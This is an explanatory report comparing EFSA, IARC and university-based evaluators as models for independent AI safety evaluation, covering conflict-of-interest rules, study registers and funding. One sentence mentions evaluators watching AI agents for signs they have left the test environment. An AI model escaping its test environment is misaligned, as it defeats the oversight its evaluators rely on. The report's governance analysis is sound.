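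Diána Bánáti, a Hungarian scientist, became chair of EFSA's management board in 2008. In September 2010 it emerged that she was also a director of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which is financed by food, chemical and pharmaceutical companies. She remained chair until 8 May 2012, when she resigned at EFSA's request, according to New Food's *EFSA Management Board Chair resigns* (2012). Agence Europe's *Diana Banati resigns from board over conflict of interests* (2012) reports that she was leaving to become ILSI Europe's executive and scientific director.

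Two days later the European Parliament voted by 321 to 306 to postpone approving EFSA's accounts for 2010. The move to postpone had begun in March, so her departure did not cause it. The European Parliament's *2010 discharge* cited her earlier links to ILSI and an official who had run EFSA's unit on genetically modified organisms. That official had joined a biotechnology company in 2008, less than two months after leaving EFSA. The Parliament also complained about poor internal management, including board meetings that cost an average of €92,630 each. It later approved the accounts, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures.

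Withholding approval of EFSA's accounts put pressure on its managers to change their rules, and it did not alter any scientific opinion. But a parliament could use the same power to punish a body for opinions the parliament disliked.

Auditors found that the problem went beyond two people. The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) concluded that none of the EU's agencies for food, medicines, chemicals and aviation safety managed conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced rules of the four, but the auditors found that most members of one EFSA scientific body had publicly advocated a concept that the same body was then reviewing. Two experts were advising a private organisation on a concept while reviewing it for EFSA. EFSA had decided that neither case involved a conflict of interest.

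EFSA also treated similar links inconsistently. Two board members gave up positions in an industry-funded organisation after media criticism, while six scientific experts kept their links to it. No rules restricted the jobs that board members or experts could take after leaving EFSA.

The audit covered the rules in force up to October 2011, so it did not assess the new independence policy that EFSA adopted that December. It also did not try to establish whether conflicts of interest had changed any opinion. In two cases where experts resigned from panels after failing to declare interests properly, EFSA itself had checked the opinions they had worked on for bias.

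### Campaigners' count of conflicted experts

In June 2017 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 46% of the 211 experts on EFSA's ten panels had a financial conflict of interest. The figure had been 59% in 2013. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment Errors* (2017) explains how the group made its count. It downloaded the experts' declarations of interest in December 2015 and checked every interest from the previous five years. It then counted two kinds of conflict:

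- A direct conflict meant that a company whose products the EU regulates had paid the expert or the expert's research team, for example through a consultancy contract or research funding. Owning shares in such a company also counted.
- An indirect conflict meant that the expert held a position in an organisation that received more than 20% of its funding from such companies.

The group found direct conflicts for 26.5% of experts and indirect conflicts for 30.3%. It first reported that more than 16% had both, then corrected this to 10.9%. The corrected figure is consistent with the headline figure of about 46% of experts with at least one kind of conflict (26.5 + 30.3 − 10.9 = 45.9).

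EFSA called the figures misleading. In NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017), an EFSA spokesperson objected that the campaigners' criteria would exclude scientists from several well-respected institutes and treated merely taking part in an industry-sponsored event as disqualifying. The two sides disagreed about which industry links matter. EFSA compared experts' interests with the work of their particular panel, while the campaigners compared them with everything EFSA regulates. EFSA had defended its approach against an earlier count in New Food's *EFSA takes due note of stakeholder report*, arguing that it could not do its job without leading scientists from universities and research bodies.

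Both sides had cases that supported them. One member of the food additives panel had a close relative who worked on quality management at Nestlé, a remote connection to most of the panel's work. But the vice-chair of the pesticides panel was receiving research money from the pesticide industry's lobby group, and EFSA's rules allowed it. Both links count equally toward the 46% figure, which is a reasonable measure of how closely EFSA's experts were tied to industry, but not of how many opinions those ties affected.

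### Cooling-off periods and what they cost

EFSA's board adopted a new independence policy on 21 June 2017, a week after the campaigners' count appeared. It introduced a broader cooling-off period, a minimum gap between working for industry and joining a panel. Research Professional News' *Food regulator under fire for weak impartiality rules* (2017) reports that the policy barred people from a panel if, in the previous two years, they had worked for, advised or received research funding from an organisation within the panel's remit. The period is five years for panel chairs and vice-chairs. People who currently work for the food industry or invest in it cannot join any panel.

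The Parliament had asked for the two-year rule to cover every company whose products EFSA assesses, and some MEPs criticised the final policy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) welcomed the inclusion of research funding, which the draft had left out, but found the scope still too narrow. According to Greens/EFA's *We want to get rid of conflict of interests*, EFSA rejected one stricter proposal on the grounds that it would lose "roughly double" the expertise already lost under the two-year rule.

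The research funding rule applies only when private money makes up more than 25% of a scientist's research budget, according to *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a study for the Parliament by Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi (2023). A toxicologist who gets a fifth of their research budget from pesticide companies can therefore still qualify for the pesticides panel.

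The best evidence on the policy's effects is Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence*, which EFSA commissioned and received in October 2023. The consultants conducted 37 interviews and collected 256 survey responses. They concluded that EFSA's reputation for independence had improved substantially among EU institutions, scientists and interest groups, and they attributed much of the improvement to the 2017 policy. Many of the people they consulted worked for or with EFSA, so they may have judged it generously. Still, Vos and colleagues also judged the policy positively overall. The improvement seems not to have extended to the wider public, because surveys showed no rise in citizens' trust in the EU's food safety system.

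The policy also made experts harder to find. Economisti Associati reported that the shortage was worst in fields where private companies pay for most of the innovation. EFSA increasingly turned to "hearing experts", who may have industry ties and can give evidence but play only a limited part in the work. It can also waive the rules for an expert it can't replace, but did so for only about 0.2% of the declarations it checked in 2022.

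The cooling-off periods were probably not the only cause of the shortage. A 2018 review of EU food law had already found that fewer scientists were applying to join the panels, and the new policy was too recent to explain much of the decline. The pay was low, and EFSA's director had said that national food agencies were increasingly reluctant to release their staff. Corporate Europe Observatory said the work also deterred young scientists, who need to publish but couldn't use the companies' confidential data in their papers. Astley (2026), in *European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets out priorities to keep pace*, reports that in October 2026 EFSA was still stressing the need to sustain its scientific expertise.

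Checking declarations also takes up senior staff time. The work took the equivalent of four full-time staff in 2019 and about ten in 2022, partly because a new computer system had failed. The consultants expected it to settle at 6.5. The checks may still miss anyone who deliberately hides an interest, because EFSA's later checks mostly compare a person's declaration with the same person's CV. EFSA found six serious omissions this way in five years.

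EFSA has coped with its growing workload partly by paying national institutes to do more of it. Its spending on outsourcing rose from €8–9 million in 2019 to nearly €35 million in 2022. Some of these institutes draft risk assessments, but their staff did not have to observe the cooling-off periods. Some of the people consulted also feared that governments could influence EFSA's work through their national institutes, a danger that the 2017 policy did not mention. Panel scientists still had to adopt the final opinions, but writing the first draft gives an institute considerable influence over the result.

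The board approved a revised independence policy in June 2024. Staff at partner institutes must now meet the same independence requirements as EFSA's working groups when they do the same work, according to EFSA (2024). The executive director now examines board members' declarations of interest, which the board used to do itself. This fixes an obvious weakness, although the board can dismiss the director.

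### Opening up the companies' studies

The cooling-off periods covered the people who judged the evidence, but companies still supplied most of it. The argument over glyphosate drew attention to this, and petitioners seeking a ban on the weedkiller questioned the secrecy of industry studies. The EU responded with the Transparency Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which took effect in March 2021.

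EFSA now publishes the studies behind an application early in the process, except for details it accepts as confidential, such as manufacturing methods. It then asks the public and other scientists for any further evidence. Vos and colleagues found that no other EU agency publishes such studies as systematically. Outsiders can check the panel's reasoning against the data, so they no longer have to rely on the experts' declarations of interest to decide whether to trust an opinion.

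A second measure prevents companies from hiding unfavourable results. Suppose a company commissions five studies of a sweetener and submits only the three that went well. The company must notify EFSA of each study's title, scope and dates when it commissions or carries out the study. The laboratory must also notify EFSA, so the company can't keep a study off the register just by not reporting it. If a notified study is missing from the application without a good reason, EFSA rejects the application. The company can resubmit it with all the studies, but the assessment starts only six months later. The same delay applies if the company relies on a study it never registered. The system is weaker outside the EU, where laboratories have to notify EFSA only if their country has agreed to this.

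The regulation also created "verification studies", which the EU pays for when there is serious controversy or the evidence conflicts. The Commission decides when to request one, so the decision-maker controls the special budget for checking disputed industry evidence. EFSA can commission other research for its own work.

The regulation brought EFSA closer to governments in one respect. Each of the 27 member states now nominates a board member, and the board also has two members from the Commission, two from the Parliament and four from interest groups. Legislators argued that this was safe because the board deals with money and administration, not scientific opinions. But the board also appoints the panels and the director, so a group of governments that wanted more cautious or more lenient experts would have a way to get them. The regulation limits this risk by requiring the director to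 propose at least twice as many suitable candidates as there are places. It also forbids governments and employers from giving experts instructions that conflict with their independence.

The Commission must also evaluate EFSA every five years, with the first evaluation due by 28 March 2026, according to DG SANTE's *Information on Commission's evaluation of EFSA's performance (2017-2024)* (2024). EFSA previously arranged its own external evaluations. This change is more credible than letting EFSA choose its own examiners, but the institution that receives EFSA's opinions now also assesses its performance.

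Companies complain that EFSA is too slow. *Open letter for a high performing EFSA*, from FoodDrinkEurope, the food and drink industry's main lobby group, argues that delays discourage businesses from entering the EU market. EFSA admitted in FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025) that it needed to work faster. EFSA (2026) reported that its timeliness was 89% in 2025, the same as in 2024 and below its target of 94%. But it closed 610 questions, up from 550 the year before.

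These figures don't show how much of the delay comes from the transparency rules. Some of it certainly does, because public consultation can extend a deadline by up to seven weeks and a missing study delays a company by six months. The shortage of experts and the volume of applications probably contribute too.

### What transfers to AI evaluation

EFSA mostly reviews studies that applicants supply, while AI evaluators run their own tests, which limits how much of EFSA's design a government could copy. Companies give EFSA their data because they can't sell a new additive or pesticide without authorisation. An AI evaluator with the same legal identity, but no licensing system behind it, would still have to ask developers for access to their models.

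An AI evaluation body would also have to be staffed differently from EFSA. Professors can review a file of studies at occasional meetings, but it takes full-time engineers to run thousands of attempts at a hacking task or watch AI agents for signs that they have left the test environment. Outside panels could still review the test plan beforehand and the findings afterwards.

Speed is another obstacle. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos within a week, while EFSA's public consultation alone can add several weeks. An AI evaluator could publish a short finding first and open the supporting evidence to outside review later.

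EFSA's publication rules would transfer more easily. Its law protects confidential data but never allows conclusions about health effects to stay secret. An AI law could likewise require an evaluator to publish its conclusion that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons, while keeping the prompts and answers secret. Such a law would have made it unlawful for the US centre to stop publishing, without forcing it to help attackers. A duty to publish dissents would also show readers when evaluators disagreed about how dangerous a model was.

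A register of studies like EFSA's would be useful in AI because developers choose which of their own test results to publish. A law could require developers and their contractors to register important safety tests before starting them. Developers test models constantly during training, so the law would have to specify which tests must be registered. Limiting the register to the final tests before release would make it easier to enforce, but a developer could run the tests informally first and register only those it expected to go well.

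Of the EFSA rules that could be copied, cooling-off periods would have the biggest drawback. EFSA had the most trouble finding experts in fields where companies fund most of the innovation, and advanced AI is an extreme example of such a field. A strict two-year ban would exclude many of the people who know how the largest models work. EFSA's use of hearing experts offers a partial solution, since a developer's engineers could explain a model and answer questions while people without a recent stake in the company wrote and signed the report.

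## Panels of outside experts: the International Agency for Research on Cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), based in Lyon, convenes a new group of scientists for each meeting, whereas EFSA's panels are permanent and its staff prepare much of their work. The group decides whether particular substances, jobs or habits can cause cancer, and IARC publishes the results in a series called the Monographs.

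The United States helped to found IARC in 1965, according to IARC (2026). The agency belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO) but has its own statute, budget and member states, which numbered 30 in early 2026. The member states and WHO's director-general sit on a Governing Council that elects IARC's director, normally for five years, according to IARC (2026). A separate Scientific Council reviews the agency's research.

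Member states share 70% of the core budget equally and divide the rest roughly by ability to pay. The three largest payers, the United States, China and Japan, each owe about €1.7 million for 2026, or 6.6% of the total, according to IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027* (2026). A single government can therefore damage IARC by leaving, but it can't by itself close the agency or dismiss the director.

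A small secretariat at IARC organises the Monographs, and unpaid outside scientists write and adopt the evaluations. Most of IARC's 429 personnel do other cancer research.

### One Monograph, from nomination to vote

Every five years a group of outside advisers recommends what IARC should evaluate, after a public call for nominations. There must be evidence that people are exposed to a nominated subject and some reason to suspect that it causes cancer. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) gives the director the final choice of subjects and dates. WHO can ask IARC to drop a subject but can't require it to. IARC announces each meeting about a year ahead.

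Everyone who takes part must declare their interests, and an IARC compliance officer checks the forms. A scientist with a relevant conflict can't join the working group, but IARC can invite them as a "specialist" if their knowledge is essential. Like EFSA's hearing experts, specialists answer questions but do not help decide the classification. IARC also admits observers with scientific credentials, including from companies. IARC's *List of Participants* (2018) asked outsiders not to lobby the experts and promised that the agency would "publicly reveal any attempt to influence the meeting".

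The working group relies on publicly available studies, mainly journal articles and government reports. Members draft their sections in advance and then meet in Lyon for eight days. Subgroups rate the evidence from studies of humans, of laboratory animals and of how the agent affects cells. The full group combines the ratings, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. A medical journal publishes a summary, including any significant minority view, about two and a half weeks later.

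The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) places each agent in one of four groups. The numbers come from ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026).

| Group | Meaning | Agents, July 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | 98 | Red meat, night shift work, glyphosate |
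| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | 329 | Aspartame, whole-leaf aloe vera extract |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 498 | Coffee, paracetamol |

The groups rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence for each is strong. When IARC classified processed meat in 2015, it cited estimates that diets high in processed meat caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from smoking.

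Critics have long complained that IARC almost never clears an agent of causing cancer. Infante (2018), in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, replied that a high share of positive findings is expected because IARC selects agents that scientists already suspect. Even so, IARC has placed nearly half of all agents in Group 3, which means that there was not enough evidence to decide whether they cause cancer.

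### Glyphosate: two answers in eight months

In March 2015 an IARC working group of 17 scientists from 11 countries classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. Genetic Literacy Project's *Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC* (2018) reports that the classification was based on "limited" evidence in humans, for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, and "sufficient" evidence in animals. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

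The two bodies had different jobs. IARC asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer under any circumstances, and it included studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. EFSA was advising on whether the EU should keep glyphosate on the market, so it looked mainly at the pure substance and set limits for safe intake.

IARC and EFSA disagreed about whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all. The common explanation, that IARC assessed hazard and EFSA assessed risk, accounts for only part of the dispute, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard.

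One reason was that EFSA and IARC had different evidence. EFSA worked from a German government review of studies that manufacturers had submitted, many of them unpublished. It therefore had more data than IARC, but outsiders could check less of it.

They also interpreted some of the same data differently. In one study, researchers fed male mice glyphosate at three doses and kept a fourth group untreated, with about 50 mice in each group. Kidney carcinomas, which are rare in mice, appeared in none of the untreated or low-dose mice, one at the middle dose and two at the high dose.

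- IARC's group looked for a trend across all four groups. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would produce a rise with dose this steep about 4% of the time, which is just low enough to count as statistically significant.
- EFSA gave more weight to comparing each dose with the untreated group. If three mice had been nobody's concern and only the top dose and the untreated group mattered, two tumours against none would be unremarkable, since chance would put both in the treated group about a quarter of the time.

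EFSA added that such tumours appeared only at extremely high doses and that other studies did not show them consistently. Both approaches have some merit. A trend test makes better use of small numbers, but anyone who runs many of them will find some trends by chance.

The human evidence was equally debatable. Several studies had found that lymphoma patients were more likely than other people to have used glyphosate, but a large American study that followed farmers over time had found no such link. IARC's group thought the patient studies credible enough to count as limited evidence, while EFSA found the results too inconsistent.

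### The open letter and the missing study

In late November 2015, 96 scientists led by Christopher Portier, a former US government toxicologist, urged the EU's health commissioner to disregard EFSA's conclusion. They argued that EFSA had wrongly dismissed the animal tumours and had relied on studies other scientists couldn't read. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, told the European Parliament that collecting signatures belonged to a "Facebook age of science". He defended EFSA's methods in a written reply in January 2016 and pointed out that EFSA had considered important studies IARC had not.

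Url was right that signatures don't settle a scientific question. But the letter's complaint about secrecy was sound, and the EU later accepted it by making EFSA publish the companies' studies.

Portier also had a conflict of interest. He attended IARC's meeting as an invited specialist and later testified that lawyers suing Monsanto had paid him as a consultant. A declaration of interests can't cover work that someone takes on after the meeting.

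IARC's rule on public evidence let outsiders check everything the working group had relied on, but it also excluded some of the best human data. The group's chair, Aaron Blair, had helped run the American study of farmers and knew of newer results that again showed no link with lymphoma, but the group could not use them because they were unpublished. Blair later testified that they would have made the "probably carcinogenic" classification less likely. An updated analysis of more than 54,000 people, published in 2017, found no overall link.

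### Lawsuits and pressure from Congress

IARC's classifications can have large consequences, even though the agency doesn't recommend what to ban. California law requires the state to list substances that IARC has linked to cancer, and a listing normally triggers warning labels. The state listed glyphosate in 2017 for this reason, but federal courts later blocked the warning. An AI law that attached restrictions to a hazard rating would similarly let the people doing the rating make part of the government's decision.

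According to Columbia Gorge News, lawyers have used IARC's findings in hundreds of thousands of American lawsuits over products including Roundup and baby powder. In 2018 a jury awarded a school groundskeeper with lymphoma $289 million, which courts later cut to about $20 million. Bayer, which bought Roundup's maker, Monsanto, in 2018, agreed in 2020 to pay around $10 billion to settle most of the claims. The Supreme Court has since blocked Roundup cancer suits, according to a video published with Etzel's *Cancer cases projected to nearly double by 2050* (2026).

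Republicans in Congress challenged IARC's US funding. In 2016 House oversight committee chairman Jason Chaffetz wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds some of IARC's work. IARC's director responded with "clarifications and corrections". The House science committee then warned that it might reconsider taxpayer funding. Genetic Literacy Project's *US House science committee warns IARC it ‘may reconsider taxpayer funding’* notes that Reuters found significant changes to a key part of the glyphosate assessment between draft and publication. IARC replied that drafts change because the experts discuss them. That is a fair answer, but IARC keeps the drafts and discussions confidential, so outsiders can't easily see why the text changed.

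In 2018 the House Appropriations Committee moved to withhold about $2 million a year from IARC over its glyphosate finding (Williams, *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program*). IARC kept the classification despite this threat from one of its largest funders, which is stronger evidence of actual independence than any formal guarantee.

### Aspartame: publishing hazard and risk together

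The glyphosate dispute also embarrassed WHO. In 2016 a panel run by WHO and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. This was compatible with IARC's finding, because IARC had assessed hazard and the panel had assessed the risk from diet, but many people thought WHO was contradicting itself. In 2017 WHO's member states asked for better coordination.

The two sides tried this with aspartame, a sweetener used in diet drinks. In July 2023 IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence about liver cancer. The same day a WHO panel on food additives published its own risk assessment and kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is:

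70 × 40 = 2,800 milligrams a day

A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, so this person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming they got none from other food. Consumers learn far more from this than from the words "possibly carcinogenic".

It was only a partial remedy. Reuters had already reported the expected classification, so the public heard about the hazard two weeks before it heard about the risk. The approach also requires a second body to have an assessment ready at the same time, and often none will.

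The revised procedure that IARC put to its council in May 2026 provides for joint announcements when both assessments are ready or nearly ready. WHO may comment on IARC's press releases before they go out, but not on the scientific summaries, which the working group writes with the secretariat's scientists. AI evaluators could similarly let ministers comment on the announcement but not on the report.

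### IARC's money after the US left WHO

The United States formally left WHO in January 2026, according to HealthDay's *Trump Officially Cuts Ties With WHO, Ending Decades-Long Partnership* (2026). It did not leave IARC at the same time. American representatives attended the Governing Council in May, and IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026) record that the council gave the United States a seat on its new budget committee.

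The United States has stayed a member of IARC but fallen behind on its dues. On 20 February it owed €4.5 million, including €2.8 million from earlier years, according to IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026). A member loses its vote once its arrears reach a year's dues, and the American arrears were well past that level. Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026) reported in March that the NIH was also cutting ties. Losing NIH support could matter more than losing the dues, which are only about 3% of IARC's spending, because an NIH institute has helped fund the Monographs since 1982.

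The pressure became public on 8 June, when HHS's *Joint statement on preeminence of US government regulating health risks for Americans* accused IARC of advancing "politicized narratives" and objected to "equating red meat to tobacco products". But IARC puts them in different categories, red meat in Group 2A and tobacco in Group 1. If a health ministry can misread these categories, ordinary readers probably will too.

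The Environmental Protection Agency had made a related complaint when IARC classified the weedkiller atrazine as probably carcinogenic. The agency objected, as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *US EPA dismisses WHO cancer agency determination*, that the same category included red meat, night shifts and hairdressing. This was accurate but did not weaken the evidence on atrazine.

IARC's financial trouble extends beyond the United States. Unpaid dues rose from €6.5 million to €10.2 million during 2025, according to IARC's *Financial Report, Report of the External Auditor, and Financial Statements* (2026). Iran, the largest debtor, gave notice that it would leave in August 2026 while owing €5.4 million, according to IARC's *Notification of Withdrawal of a Participating State* (2026). The agency has abolished senior scientific posts, and its staff association complained in May that the losses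 had fallen overwhelmingly on scientists. Spreading the cost among 30 governments protects IARC from sudden closure, but the agency can still decline slowly when several of them stop paying.

### How much of the model suits AI

IARC's scientific standing is high. The toxicologist Dave Dorman, who has himself served on several working groups, called the Monographs "probably the authoritative global reference" on cancer hazards, as quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Even governments that reject particular findings have to respond to them, as the American statement shows.

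Industry's main criticisms concern quality control. The American Chemistry Council objects that IARC demands peer-reviewed studies from others but doesn't submit its own evaluations to outside peer review. An AI panel could meet that objection by sending its draft to scientists who didn't help write it, and by publishing their comments.

IARC's method would be harder to adapt. The agency runs no experiments for its evaluations, holds about three meetings a year and uses public evidence. That works for a chemical that people have used for decades. With AI, the most important evidence is often a test of an unreleased model, and a newer one may replace that model before a panel meets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an intergovernmental commission to build scientific consensus on AI, and identifies politicisation and the limited research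 available as its likely main difficulties.

Two international panels now do similar work but choose their members differently. The International AI Safety Report began at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. The British government asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Bengio and a team of independent writers decide the content, and around 100 experts contribute. Governments can comment on drafts but can't veto a finding. The UK institute provides the secretariat, so the report depends on one government for its administration.

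The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 members after an open call for candidates, and the assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American opposition. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Those rules give the panel a stronger claim to represent the world than a chair picked by one country has, but they also limit how many specialists it can take from the few countries and companies that build the largest models.

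Both panels review existing research, and neither tests models nor has a right to see unreleased ones. Some of their members may see unreleased models in their other jobs, under confidentiality agreements. They could then be in Blair's position in 2015, knowing a result that would change the panel's conclusion but unable to use it.

A panel could avoid this if a testing body gave all the panel's members the unpublished results in confidence and let them publish their judgement. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate a model on its behalf, using the Commission's legal power to demand access.

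## Universities and laboratories run under contract

Most of the experts on IARC's and EFSA's panels work at universities, and a government can also pay universities to run tests. Singapore has placed its AI safety institute inside a university. Canada and India each keep a small government office that pays research teams elsewhere. The United States also funds laboratories run by contractors.

All three arrangements let a government use scientists who are not civil servants. They differ in who signs agreements with AI developers, who controls the computers, and who can end the work.

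### Singapore: a university centre with a government agency in front

In June 2022 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for the digital economy, appointed Nanyang Technological University to set up a Digital Trust Centre. IMDA and the National Research Foundation put S$50 million into it for research on subjects such as privacy and digital identity (Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*). The government later made the centre its AI safety institute as well. IMDA handles policy and relations with other governments, and works with the centre on technical testing (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*).

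*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that Singapore's institute had led, and run models in, all three joint tests published by the international network of AI safety institutes by October 2026. The second test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download and run. Singapore gave them more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. A third model graded the answers, and the people who checked its grades disagreed with more than 5% of them in six of the languages, and with 18.9% in Japanese. This is a useful warning because evaluators increasingly rely on AI graders.

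The third test covered agents and looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the two models Model A and Model B because the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank products. The old Bureau of Standards used to leave out brand names in a similar way. Leaving out names keeps developers comfortable, but a hospital can't use the results to choose an AI agent. Singapore also worked with South Korea on 12 everyday office and customer service tasks. They found that an agent could finish a job correctly and still mishandle private data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*.

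University researchers are well suited to this kind of work, and most of it needs only models already on sale or free to download. Governments and companies arrange any earlier access between themselves. Microsoft signed an AI safety agreement with IMDA in June 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). Anthropic signed one with the digital ministry in October. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that Anthropic's agreement includes technical exchanges on evaluating its models, but an Anthropic executive said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased ones.

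Singapore's institute is therefore a university centre in its research but largely a government body otherwise. The state pays for it, represents it abroad and negotiates with developers. The state also has a financial stake in Anthropic, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026. The centre's goals include helping companies bring products to market. A professor there may feel freer than a civil servant to publish a bad result about Anthropic, but housing the institute at a university doesn't remove the government's financial interest in the company.

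### Canada and India: a small office and many teams

Canada's institute is an office in the innovation ministry, with C$50 million over five years from 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes two ways the institute pays for research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation outside the ministry, awards grants to academics who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, the government's research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. The council had started 13 by late 2025, on subjects including deepfakes, safe robots and benchmarks for AI models.

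The grants are small. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), about a quarter of the institute's average yearly budget. Its first ten projects each got C$100,000 for one year, enough to support one or two junior researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Grants of this size can produce good papers that a minister would find hard to edit, but they can't keep a team of engineers ready to test a new model within a week.

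The joint tests suggest that Canada lacks such a team, or at least didn't use one for them. Canadian staff translated prompts, checked answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada ran a model in any of the three tests. Canada is rich and has some of the world's best-known AI researchers, so a general shortage of money or talent probably doesn't explain this. The records don't show whether Canada chose this role, and they may leave out some of its work.

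Canada's institute has also had limited access to models. It signed an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer. In April 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Reading a company's procedures is much less informative than testing its model. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos in June, it authorised Canada's cybersecurity agency to use the model, as Reevely and Osman reported in *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (2026).

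The Canadian government appears to have noticed the gap, as its June 2026 AI strategy includes C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for model evaluations, according to Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy*. In October Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) credits Canada with research strengths and Britain with testing expertise. The two countries agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations.

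India's institute, announced in January 2025, has a hub in the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the IT ministry, and "spokes" at universities and other partners that bid for projects. The mission's approved plan gave about 200 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million) to safe and trusted AI, out of more than 100 billion rupees in total. Early projects dealt with deepfake detection, bias, and ways to remove the effect of some training data from a model. That work needs only public data and models that researchers can download. Although universities do the research, the ministry controls the agenda by setting the themes and selecting the teams.

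A network should be good at using local knowledge, but the third joint test included Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member institute. The AI graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in those two languages and in Kiswahili. Indian academics could probably have helped to improve the graders if the network had included them in the exercise.

### Short grants and free computing

Academic evaluators often depend on the companies whose models they test, because those companies give them free computing credits. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and distinguished control over what to test and how from control over the computers, data, money and model access needed for the test.

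An African research community designed Uhura, a set of safety and knowledge tests in six African languages. But the team used free credits from OpenAI to test models, including OpenAI's own, and several of its authors worked for the company. Another project, IrokoBench, relied on five separate short-term sources of support. Both teams published their results freely but couldn't count on repeating the tests when new models came out.

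None of the company programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A researcher whose result is awkward for the company can't know whether it will affect next year's application. The study reports no case of a company punishing a researcher this way, but the uncertainty alone might make researchers cautious, much as voluntary model access can make government institutes cautious.

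Only two of the 12 projects had what the study calls high independence, and both controlled the design and the resources. This is partly to be expected, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. No project achieved high independence through control over design alone, which is the more useful finding.

A South African university project on the sentiment of tweets used the universities' own computers and some paid cloud services, without a dedicated grant. Small studies can therefore be independent without much money. Running an AI agent through thousands of long hacking tasks costs far more, and a government that wants academics to do it would have to pay for the computing.

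### How universities can fail their evaluators

Academic freedom protects researchers from ministers, but a university can still close their institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it studied the dangers of advanced AI long before governments did. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024.

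Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites the closure as evidence that institutional politics can endanger university centres. The institute did research and did not test models for a government, so the case is only a partial guide. But government evaluators housed in a university would face the same risk, so the state should write a minimum term and a long notice period into the contract, and keep the right to move the staff, data and equipment elsewhere.

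Wallsten would avoid both universities and governments by giving a research institute a permanent endowment that its donors could not take back. With about 14 scholars, it would cost $12 million a year and need no access to developers' models. An evaluator is much more expensive. If an endowment pays out 4% a year, matching the UK institute's £66 million budget would take:

£66 million ÷ 0.04 = £1.65 billion

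A government could afford that, but few would hand over so much money and give up control of it.

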